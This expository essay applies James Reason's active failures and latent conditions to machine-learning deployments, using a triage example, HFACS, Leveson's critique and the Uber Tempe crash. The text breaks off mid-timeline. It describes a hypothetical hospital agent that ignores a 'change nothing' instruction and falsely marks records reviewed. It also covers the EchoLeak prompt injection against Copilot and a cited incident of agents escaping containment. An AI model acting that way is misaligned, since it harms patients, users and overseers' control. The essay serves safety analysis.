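# Active Failures and Latent Factors in High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployments

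## What active failures and latent factors are

In safety science, an active failure is an error or unsafe act that has an almost immediate effect, such as a driver passing a red signal or a nurse programming an infusion pump wrongly. A latent factor is a condition of the organisation, the design or the data that exists before the event and makes such an error more likely to happen or to go uncaught. Examples include a badly placed signal and a hospital's use of several types of pump, which makes programming errors more likely. The pump examples come from *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Both terms grew out of the study of disasters at nuclear plants and chemical works and on ferries and railways, where inquiries found that the people nearest the accident had often inherited the defects that caused it.

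The same pair of terms applies to machine learning systems, which are software that follows patterns fitted to past data rather than rules written by a programmer. A deployment is high-stakes when a wrong output can deprive someone of their health, liberty, livelihood or life. When such a system does harm, the first thing anyone sees is a wrong score, an operator who did not step in, or a program that took an unauthorised action. That failure usually has a longer history involving data, tests, staffing and deadlines.

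### Reason's definitions

The distinction between active and latent failures comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, defined active failures as errors and violations with an immediate adverse effect, and associated them with front-line operators such as control room staff, ships' crews, train drivers and pilots. He defined latent failures as decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and breach the system's defences. Their defining feature was that they were present well before anyone could have recognised an accident in the making. Reason expected them to come mostly from people far from the controls in time and space: designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance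 staff.

One of Reason's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge harbour with its bow doors open. He counted this oversight by the crew among the active failures. But the crew was overworked and understaffed, and management was pressing them hard to keep to a tight docking schedule at Dover.

Ten years later, in *Human error*, an article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, Reason (2000) wrote of "latent conditions" where he had earlier written "latent failures". Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of Reason's accident models, trace the change to advice from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked on those models with him. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a latent condition without being an error in itself. Reason's article likewise says that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they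 need not be". The wording matters because an investigator looking for a "failure" will look for somebody upstream who failed, and so move the blame from the nurse to the manager, even if the manager's choice was reasonable at the time.

The 2000 article also describes two ways latent conditions do harm. They can provoke errors in the workplace through time pressure, understaffing, fatigue or poor equipment, or they can leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as untrusted alarms and unworkable procedures.

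Both of Reason's definitions concern people, which makes them hard to apply to machine learning. In 1990 he listed technical faults separately from active failures, as another sort of local trigger, and he would presumably have put a model's wrong output there. But when a model does work that a clinician used to do, its error reaches the patient by the same path as the clinician's would have, so it makes more sense to count errors by an automated system as active failures too. Otherwise many accidents with unattended software would have no active failure, which Reason treated as an exception. He observed in *Error Enforcing Conditions* that latent conditions alone are sometimes enough to breach the defences, and gave the fire at King's Cross Underground station as an example.

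"Latent" here means dormant. A latent factor in the safety sense may be in plain view, in a documented line of code or on a staff rota. The term is unrelated to the latent variables of statistics, which are unobserved quantities that a model infers from other measurements, and to the "latent factor models" that shops use to recommend products.

### A triage model and a missing blood test

Suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates each emergency department patient's chance of serious deterioration within a day of arrival. One of the inputs is blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen. A patient arrives at three in the afternoon. Nobody has drawn blood yet, so the lactate field is empty, and the software fills empty fields with a normal value. The model returns a low risk score. The triage nurse accepts it and sends the patient to the waiting room, where he collapses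 at six.

A toy formula shows how much one empty field can matter. Let the risk be 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.8 × (lactate − 1) and lactate is in millimoles per litre. The patient's true lactate is 5, which gives z = 0.2 and a risk of about 55%. Because the field is empty, the software uses 1 instead, which gives z = −3 and a risk of about 5%. If the hospital sends everyone above 20% straight to a doctor, this patient will not be sent.

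Replacing a missing lactate result with a normal value was understandable. In the records the developers used to build the model, doctors had ordered the test when a patient looked ill, so patients without a result were mostly well, and the model did fine when the developers tested it on similar records. But when a patient has just arrived at the emergency department, a missing result means only that nobody has taken blood yet.

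Safety researchers call the people in direct contact with the task the sharp end, and those who shape its conditions from a distance the blunt end. AHRQ's *Active Error (or Active Failure)* explains the image with a scalpel, which the person closest to the patient may literally be holding. In a chapter on human performance at the sharp end of medicine, Cook and Woods put managers, system architects, designers and suppliers of technology at the blunt end. For medicine, they add regulators, hospital administrators, nursing managers and insurance companies.

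In the invented hospital the nurse is at the sharp end, and so is the model's score. If the software could reorder the queue by itself, that action would be there too. The blunt end is more crowded:

- The data came from patients whose doctors had already decided which tests to order.
- The labels counted a transfer to intensive care as deterioration, and so missed patients who died before anyone could move them.
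- The training objective rewarded accuracy averaged over all patients, so a few very bad scores cost little.
- The developers never tested the model on patients who had just arrived.
- One nurse was covering two desks.
- The hospital wanted the system running before winter, and its purchase contract set a figure for accuracy without a word about incomplete records.

Something similar may have happened in real hospitals. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, discusses a model that the health-records company Epic Systems supplied to hundreds of US hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 study found that the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at one of them, Michigan Medicine. Santoro attributes this to the records, in which key laboratory values were late or were in fields the model could not parse. This explanation is his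 own, and the high miss rate does not establish it, because a poorly built model would also miss cases.

### Three tests for telling them apart

Reason's definitions lead to three questions about any element of an accident: whether its effect was immediate or delayed, whether it arose at the sharp end or the blunt end, and whether it is still there after the event. For most elements of the hospital case, all three answers point to the same classification, either active failure or latent factor.

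| Element | Timing of the effect | Position | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse accepts the low score | Immediate | Sharp end | Over |
| The model returns 5% | Immediate | Sharp end | Over, but repeatable |
| The software fills empty fields with normal values | Delayed by months | Blunt end | Still there |
| The screen does not show which inputs were missing | Delayed by months | Blunt end | Still there |
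| One nurse covers two desks | Delayed until a busy hour | Blunt end | Still there tomorrow |

The "immediate" effect of an active failure is the loss of the patient's protection, and the injury may come later. The patient collapsed three hours after triage, but he lost his early examination by a doctor as soon as the nurse accepted the score. The rule for empty fields, by contrast, had been in the software since its development and had not affected patients whose blood results were in.

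A person's position in the system is the weakest test for telling active failures from latent ones. Reason wrote only that latent failures were most likely to come from people at a distance, and he did not make distance part of the definition. A nurse who tapes over a noisy alarm creates a latent condition while working directly with patients.

Persistence is the most useful distinction for repair. If the hospital retrains or dismisses the nurse, the software will still fill empty fields with normal values when a different nurse sees the next patient without a blood result. Reason's 1990 paper makes a related argument about "types" and "tokens": a general deficiency such as poor training leads to many particular errors, and removing it could in principle remove a whole class of them, while trying to prevent the particular errors one by one is futile because most of them are unforeseeable.

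Latent factors can persist for many years. Santoro describes a US missile strike in February 2026 on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation found that the targeting database still listed the school as a military facility, an entry that had been wrong for at least a decade. Whatever part AI played in choosing the target, all three tests classify the strike as the active failure and the database entry as a latent factor. Santoro adds that a human analyst using the same database would have reached the same conclusion, so a human check could have helped only if the analyst had another source to consult.

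### Where the tests disagree

The 5% score arose at the sharp end and had an immediate effect, but its cause dates from training, months earlier. The score given for this patient at three o'clock is the active failure. The model's learned weights and the rule for empty fields, which together produce such scores, are latent factors. Human slips also have a background, in tiredness or habit, but nobody can replay them, and Reason thought the specific forms of active failures were hard to foresee. A model of this kind, by contrast, makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same inputs, at every hospital that runs the same version, and a tester who thinks of leaving the lactate field empty can produce the mistake before any patient arrives.

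Problems can also arise after training. Data drift is a change in the data a deployed model receives, relative to the data its developers built it on. Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists both as data problems, along with missing values and label noise (wrong answers in the training data). If the invented hospital had first used its model on the wards and then moved it to the front door, it would have had both kinds of drift, because more fields would have been empty than before (covariate shift) and empty fields would no longer have gone with good health (concept drift). Drift is also a good argument for Reason's later wording, because drift that comes from an ageing population or a new virus is a condition that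 existed before the event and did not result from anyone's decision.

A faulty configuration change is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer renames a laboratory field on a Tuesday evening and mistypes the new name. From then on, no lactate result reaches the model, which scores every patient as if lactate were normal. The mistake fits AHRQ's description of an active error, one that occurs at the point of contact between a human and some part of a larger system, and it breaks the data feed at once. For a nurse who relies on the scores on Friday, the same mistake is a latent condition that is three days old. Both descriptions are correct, because the engineer is at the sharp end if the harm in question is the broken feed and at the blunt end if it is an injured patient. This may be why Reason could count maintenance staff among the likely sources of latent failures, even though they work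 directly on the equipment. Older conditions may also have played a part. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* names weak change control and unclear escalation paths (nobody knows whom to tell) among the factors that influence whether a technical failure is noticed and stays contained.

The last hard case is an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a database. The hospital assigns one to a backlog of test results, with instructions to draft summaries and change nothing. The agent marks two hundred results as "reviewed", which removes them from the doctors' lists. Its timing and position make this an active failure. We can classify it without deciding whether the agent broke its instructions deliberately in any meaningful sense, because Reason counted both unintended errors and deliberate violations as active failures.

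A latent factor made the action possible. The agent had permission to alter records, which its task did not require. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides such factors into system factors, which are choices in design and development, and contextual factors, such as the tools available to the agent. These categories overlap somewhat. An agent's reward function, the score that training pushes it to maximise, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. The agent's action also creates a latent condition, because the two hundred false marks are still in the records when a doctor looks for an overdue result the following week.

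The label on the nurse's act can change in the same way. Suppose a doctor glances through the charts at five o'clock, sees that triage has confirmed a low risk, and turns to another patient. Relative to the doctor's decision, the nurse's acceptance is a two-hour-old condition that makes a further error more likely. The same shift appears in Reason's treatment of Chernobyl. His 2000 article uses the operators who switched off one safety system after another as its example of active failure. But in 1990 he had mentioned that the test plan required the emergency core cooling system to be off, so at least one of those acts carried out a decision made beforehand. To call a factor active or latent, one therefore has to specify the harm and the point in time from which the factor is viewed.

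### Related terms

A defence is a check meant to stop an error from becoming harm. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) describes technical defences such as backup systems, human defences such as training and knowledge, and organisational defences such as procedures, certification and work rules. Reason compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes sometimes line up. In the triage case, the nurse is a defence against the model's errors but can also make errors of her own. When she accepts a wrong score, her click is both an active failure and the failure of a defence.

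Two related terms, "hazard" and "incident", cause some confusion. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI development, follows the usage of systems safety: a hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. This is close to a latent condition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reproduces, reserves "AI incident" for cases where harm follows, and uses "AI hazard" for any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's definition of a hazard therefore covers both the rule for empty fields and an afternoon when the nurse distrusted a low score and called a doctor in time.

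That afternoon would be a near miss. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes near accidents as events without damage or injury that could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances. They are worth collecting because they have the same latent factors as accidents but no dispute over liability. The same volume warns that such disputes may obscure the contributing factors after a real accident.

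A contributing factor is a condition that made the event more likely, or worse, without being sufficient for it. Reason held that accidents in well-defended systems need several causes, none of them sufficient alone, so the term "root cause" is misleading when it suggests a single one. His figures from the nuclear industry show how loosely people use the term. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes, more than two per event. Human performance problems made up 52% of them, yet Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That 8% appears to be the share the institute classified as "failure to follow procedures", which was 16% of the human performance problems. Reason attributed lack of knowledge or training, another 18% of those problems, to the organisation. Had he attributed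 it to the operators, their share would have been nearly 18% of all root causes. The blunt end accounts for most of the root causes either way, but its exact share depends on how they were classified.

The sorting usually takes place in a post-incident review, a structured written account of what happened and why. Developers often call a review of their own system a post-mortem. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* cautions that the reviewer's idea of how accidents happen shapes the procedure, and through it the results. For instance, the domino model of the 1930s represents an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person (the person's fault, the unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury). A reviewer who applied that model to the triage case would quickly settle on the nurse's inattention and have little reason to examine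 the code that fills the empty fields.

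## Accident theory: how hidden conditions lead to visible errors

Investigators have largely abandoned the domino model, and Reason's Swiss cheese model is now one of the most popular. It developed over about ten years, and Larouzee and Le Coze trace its main ideas to three people. Reason, who had spent two years at medical school, compared latent conditions in 1988 to pathogens that a body carries without falling ill. John Wreathall contributed defence in depth, the nuclear engineering practice of putting several protections between a fault and a catastrophe. Rob Lee suggested the image of Swiss cheese in the early 1990s.

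### The Swiss cheese model

Reason drew several hypotheses from the comparison with disease. The more pathogens a system has, the more likely an accident is, and complex systems have room for more of them. Senior people can create more pathogens than junior people. Above all, an organisation can look for its pathogens before anything goes wrong, much as a doctor checks heart rate and blood pressure.

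The Swiss cheese drawing dates from 1987, when Wreathall sketched a series of overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. The planes stood for senior decision makers, line managers, the preconditions of the work (such as trained operators and sound equipment), the work itself, and the defences. When Reason presented a simpler version to doctors in 2000, the planes had become slices of cheese, all of which stood for defences.

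The triage case from the previous section runs through the model like this:

1. People at the blunt end make decisions. The developers fill empty lactate fields with a normal value, and a manager gives one nurse two desks.
2. Those decisions weaken the defences. The nurse has little time to question a score, and nothing on her screen tells her that the blood test is missing.
3. A very ill patient arrives, the model returns a low score and the nurse accepts it. These are the active failures.
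4. Other defences usually stop the error. A doctor crossing the waiting room may notice that the patient looks grey.
5. Harm follows only if the holes in all the layers line up. Reason wrote that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving, so a patient who collapses at six might have been safe on an afternoon when a doctor was free at four.

Step 3 does not always require an operator's mistake. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, cites the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in which the crews did nothing unsafe and the causes were management decisions made before launch.

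Step 2 explains why Reason preferred to remove general deficiencies. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. *Hot cheese*, an article that proposes a replacement for the Swiss cheese model, mentions the common complaint that the model portrays complex systems as static. The complaint is true of the drawing, but Reason's text describes holes that move.

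### HFACS and its four levels

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) gives investigators a list of things to look for, which the Swiss cheese model lacks. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it after human error was found to be a primary cause of 80% of flight accidents in the US Navy and Marine Corps. HFACS has 19 categories of cause at four levels. The table applies the levels to the triage case.

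| Level | Example of a category | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Organisational processes | The hospital bought the model on a single accuracy figure |
| Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | A manager put one nurse on two desks |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Environmental factors | The screen does not show which inputs are missing |
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors | The nurse accepts the low score |

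Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues place Reason's active failures at the level of unsafe acts and his latent failures at the levels above it. An investigator who works through all four levels has to consider causes other than the nurse.

HFACS fits machine learning imperfectly because its levels follow the chain of command above a pilot or a nurse, whereas the people who wrote the rule for empty fields work for a different company. An investigator could record the rule as a precondition of the nurse's act, but no level covers why the developers never tested the model on new arrivals. HFACS also classifies human causes, so the model's 5% score has no obvious place in it.

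### What lies behind an AI agent's error

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* draws on HFACS and similar methods but analyzes an AI agent in place of a pilot. It calls the errors closest to the harm cognitive errors and groups them by four successive steps in a task: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. An agent repeats these steps many times during one job. A cognitive error is an observable flaw in the agent's outputs or actions, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

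The hospital's agent, which marked two hundred test results as "reviewed" although its instructions were to change nothing, could have gone wrong at any of the four steps:

- **Observation:** the instruction to change nothing was at the top of a very long input, and the agent's later steps took no account of it.
- **Understanding:** the agent treated "reviewed" as meaning "summarised".
- **Decision-making:** the agent's notes mention the prohibition, but it gave priority to clearing the backlog.
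- **Action execution:** the agent's plan was to save a draft, and it called the wrong function.

All four leave the same two hundred marks in the records, but they need different fixes. A shorter input might fix the failure of observation but would not fix the wrong function call.

System factors and contextual factors lead to the cognitive errors. System factors stay the same wherever the agent works. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors are specific to the job: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. If the agent misunderstood "reviewed", the reason might be training feedback that rewarded finished tasks, or a hospital manual that uses the word in two senses.

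The paper applies the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences, none of which was public. Even the written reasoning might not be enough, because a model's stated reasoning does not always match the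 process that produced its action.

EchoLeak also shows that "contextual" and "latent" differ. Copilot's access to the inbox existed long before any attack, so it is a latent factor. The attacker's email arrives just before the failure, so it is what Reason calls a local trigger.

The scheme covers the design of the agent, which HFACS omits because pilots are not designed. But the scheme has no category for a supervisor who never looked at the agent's log or a manager who wanted the backlog cleared by Friday. A hospital reviewing its agent's mistake would also need the upper levels of HFACS.

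### Why three weak defences can fail together

All these schemes assume that several defences stand between an error and harm. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, organisations often calculate the risk of an accident by multiplying the components' small failure probabilities, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny.

Suppose three defences can catch a wrong triage score before it affects a patient: a software check for implausible inputs, the triage nurse, and a doctor who reviews the charts. Each misses 10% of wrong scores. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of wrong scores, or one in a thousand, get past all three.

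Now suppose that 20% of deployments have a latent factor: the software writes its filled-in lactate value into the patient's chart as if a laboratory had measured it. The input check, the nurse and the doctor all find a normal result there, and each misses 40% of wrong scores. In the other 80%, the chart shows a blank and each defence misses 2.5%. The average miss rate for each defence is still 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, so a supplier who tested them one at a time across all its customers would report the same figure as before.

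| | Factor absent (80% of deployments) | Factor present (20%) | All deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given defence misses | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| All three miss | 0.0016% | 6.4% | 1.28% |
| At least one catches the error | 99.998% | 93.6% | 98.72% |

Now 1.28% of wrong scores get past all three defences, nearly 13 times the share calculated by multiplication. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one condition weakens several defences at once. Deployments with the factor produce 80% of the first defence's misses, so when the first defence misses an error, the second misses it too with a probability of 32.5%. If both miss it, the third does so with a probability of 39%.

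In general, the share of errors that pass three equally good defences is the average of p³ over all deployments, where p is the miss rate in a given deployment. Whenever p varies, that average is larger than the cube of the average p, by an amount that depends on how much p varies. If the factor raised the miss rate only to 20%, and the rate elsewhere were 7.5%, the overall average would again be 10%, but all three defences would miss 0.19% of errors, about twice the independent figure. A condition that weakened one defence and strengthened another could make joint misses rarer, for instance if frequent false alarms led nurses to examine patients more closely.

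Where the factor is present, the defences still catch 93.6% of wrong scores. A hospital with ten wrong scores a year has a 52% chance of catching all of them in the first year. In that case, its staff would reasonably conclude that the defences work.

Adding another check helps less than one would expect. A fourth defence that the latent factor weakens in the same way reduces the joint miss rate from 1.28% to 0.51%, whereas four defences that failed independently would have a joint miss rate of 0.01%. A fourth defence that the factor does not affect, with a 10% miss rate in every deployment, reduces the joint rate to 0.13%. Removing the factor from every deployment reduces it to 0.0016% without a new defence, which supports Reason's advice to drain the swamps.

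### Leveson's objection: safe parts and unsafe systems

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes the Swiss cheese model as an older conception that assumes failure is random. The calculation above shows why that assumption would be dangerous, but it is hard to find in Reason's text. He attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions, and the latent conditions he listed, such as understaffing, can affect several layers at once. Hopkins adds that barriers are often not fully independent, and that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing. The criticism does apply to the drawing, which shows separate slices with unconnected holes. Someone who knows only the drawing could easily multiply the miss rates as if the layers were independent.

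Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a deeper objection. She explains accidents as failures of control in a whole system, which includes managers and regulators as well as machines. *Unsafe at any AUC* adopts her approach. On this view, safety is an emergent property. It depends on how the parts interact, so testing them separately cannot establish it, and an accident can happen even when no part has failed.

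The triage case could be such an accident. The software filled empty fields as its specification required, the model reached its promised accuracy on the test data, and the nurse followed the hospital's procedure for low scores, so a defective slice would be hard to find. Leveson's approach starts from the hazard, which here is an untested patient whom the system treats as tested. Engineers then either remove the hazard, by having the software withhold a score until the blood result arrives, or add a control that returns the system to a safe state, such as an alert when a patient has waited half an hour without a test.

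*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a real example from health care. Developers built a model to find patients who needed extra care and used past healthcare costs as the measure of need. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. A test of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

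Leveson also criticises the Swiss cheese model directly, writing in a passage Hopkins quotes that Reason "reinvented the domino model" with slices in place of dominoes. Hopkins replies by distinguishing two meanings of "cause". One falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next, whereas a hole in one slice has no effect on the next slice, which will normally stop the error. Each barrier's failure is therefore necessary for the accident but not sufficient. Hopkins wrote this for a volume in Reason's honour and is hardly neutral, but his reply agrees with Reason's own view that no single cause is enough.

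He is less convincing on accidents in which no part failed. He answers Leveson by saying that organisational factors are systemic factors, and that her approach is very similar to Reason's. Under both approaches, investigators should look at management and design. But if nobody ever planned a check for missing blood tests, the Swiss cheese model can describe its absence only as a hole in a slice that never existed. In machine learning, many harms come from a badly chosen target or an untested setting, so Leveson's approach leads investigators to examine the design sooner.

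Past accidents do not settle which theory is right, because each side interprets them differently. Reason treats Chernobyl as a case of operators violating procedures. *Unsafe at any AUC* says that investigators found no specific component failures or departures from procedure there, and attributes the disaster to interactions between parts that worked as their designers had imagined. Larouzee and Le Coze suspect that the criticism of Reason partly reflects commercial interests, such as consulting work. They conclude that his model remains relevant because of its systemic foundations and its long use in high-risk industries, but the model's long use and the critics' motives are not evidence about how accidents happen.

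### Where an investigation stops

The nurse accepted a wrong score because the screen did not show that the blood test was missing. The developers had designed the screen that way because they expected complete records, since their data came from patients whose doctors had already ordered the tests. They used those data because the hospital wanted the system before winter. Each cause can be traced to an earlier one, and the explicit or tacit rule by which an investigation stops tracing them is called the stop rule.

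Hopkins accepts that the series of causes has no natural end, because any accident has infinitely many causes of the form "but for this, it would not have happened". For example, an injured worker would have been safe if he had stayed at home that day. Hopkins's stop rule is to keep only the causes that someone can control.

Reason came to think that investigators were going too far in their ever-wider search for remote factors. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) reports two conference talks from 2003 in which he expressed these doubts. Such factors explain little about the particular accident, many systems share them, and managers mostly cannot change them. A more exhaustive inquiry will also find more of them. He suggested that the search might be reaching diminishing returns.

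Control is a sensible criterion, but how it applies depends on who is investigating. The hospital cannot rewrite the supplier's software, so its own review would probably end with the nurse's workload and a request for a better screen. The supplier can change the rule for empty fields but not the hospital's staffing. A regulator could trace the error further back, to the tests a supplier must pass before a sale. All three could investigate honestly and publish different lists of causes, so a reader needs to know who wrote the list and which causes the writer had the power to change.

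Missing records can also end an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for violations of its usage policies. If a doctor finds the agent's false marks after two months and nobody else has kept the logs, the reviewers can tell what the agent did but not which of the four cognitive errors it made.

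### Conditions that are always there

Young and colleagues argue that every organisation has weaknesses, so an investigator who looks for latent conditions after an accident is certain to find some. This objection is more basic than the one about the length of the search.

Young and colleagues' main case is a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a flooded runway at Bangkok in September 1999. None of the 410 people on board was seriously injured. The approach had gone badly, and the captain told the first officer to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later, the captain pulled back the thrust levers to land after all, without telling the first officer or taking control from him. The official investigators, who used Reason's model, found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues reply that these deficiencies do not explain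 why the captain changed his mind, which they think should have been the inquiry's main question. They suspect stress, fatigue and perhaps something like panic, and note that researchers on human error have paid little attention to emotion.

They also claim that if the captain's act was irrational, none of the latent failures was relevant. This does not follow, because a latent factor can weaken a defence without provoking the error. Training for flooded runways may not have influenced the captain's decision, but it may still have affected whether the aircraft stopped in time.

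Their stronger, more general point, which Reason himself had made in 2003, is that the presence of remote factors does not distinguish accidents from normal operation. In the triage calculation, 93.6% of errors caused no harm even where the factor was present, so a visitor to one of those hospitals would usually have found the factor and no harm. But the factor was present in 99.9% of the cases in which all three defences failed and in only 20% of deployments overall, so it does distinguish the two groups if someone has counted both. An investigator who sees only the accidents finds the factor in nearly every one and cannot tell whether it is just as common elsewhere. Collections of incidents usually lack data on normal operation for comparison.

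Hindsight adds to the difficulty, and later experiments on how people judge known outcomes confirm this. Young and colleagues recommend working forward along the timeline, from what people knew at each moment, instead of backwards from the crash. They concede that fixing latent conditions makes an organisation safer even when those conditions were only tenuously connected to the accident.

Larouzee and Le Coze answer the objection by returning to Reason's 1988 comparison of latent conditions with pathogens. They read its main contribution as the demand that organisations find these conditions in advance, and Reason already accepted that any accident analysis was likely to turn some up. This reading makes the theory more useful but harder to confirm. The best evidence for it would be an organisation that listed its latent factors beforehand, removed some, and then had fewer accidents than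 a similar organisation that had not done so.

### From *Challenger* to AI developers

Some latent factors are known well before an accident. Engineers had documented erosion of the rubber O-ring seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets years before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the continued flights to the "normalisation of deviance", in which a practice that violates a safety norm comes to seem normal because it is repeated without disaster. This can happen without anyone being reckless, and the people who approved the launch believed it was safe.

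*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies building advanced AI are prone to the same drift. It takes four mechanisms from the literature on organisational failure and illustrates them with three disasters.

Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the cold might make the seals fail, but by then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same shift in the competition between AI companies and between the United States and China.

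They call their second mechanism false assurance from prior success. Each shuttle flight that survived O-ring erosion made the next one easier to approve, and they argue that good benchmark results and uneventful releases now have the same effect in AI development.

Structural secrecy means the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators had become used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them. The AI counterpart would be a safety team whose findings never influence the decision to release a model.

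Oversight can also lose its independence. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. AI developers likewise write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies.

The parallels are plausible, and the paper acknowledges their limits. It uses the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and it says that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. As evidence that the problem is general, it also cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalisation in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to rail. But Reason's remark about remote factors applies here too, because if the mechanisms are present in every industry, finding them at an AI company cannot show that the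 company is closer to disaster than a railway is.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the direct evidence from AI companies is ambiguous. Safety researchers have resigned in public and companies have revised their safety policies, but organisations learning under difficult conditions might look much the same. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows that a defence failed, but not that the company had gradually come to accept the weakness, as normalisation would require.

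The industries also differ. An engineer can measure the erosion of a seal, but researchers often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal variation, which makes drift harder to notice. However, AI companies employ safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough while the organisational structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

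An analogy of this kind can show that a mechanism is possible and help investigators decide where to look for it, but it cannot establish how likely the mechanism is to be at work in a particular company, still less how likely a disaster is. Some parts of the argument do not need the analogy, however. Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, but the absence of disaster is weak evidence of safety. In the triage example, a hospital that knows only that 20% of deployments have the hidden factor, and then catches ten wrong scores out of ten, should lower its estimate that its own deployment has the factor from 20% to about 11%.

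Barkett and colleagues propose a test of whether companies are learning or deviance is becoming normal. If companies are learning, revisions of their safety policies should follow new information about safety. Otherwise, the revisions should follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive. The revision histories are public, so researchers could run the test now, although they would have trouble telling the two explanations apart in any month when a rival's release and a safety incident came close together.

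## Formal investigations of single accidents

Accident investigators can sometimes trace a visible error back to the decisions behind it, because they obtain logs, video and internal policies and can question the people involved. The fullest public example for machine learning is the investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

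Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). The system did all the driving on a route that Uber had mapped. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

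| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
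| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent, and the system withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; the system plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

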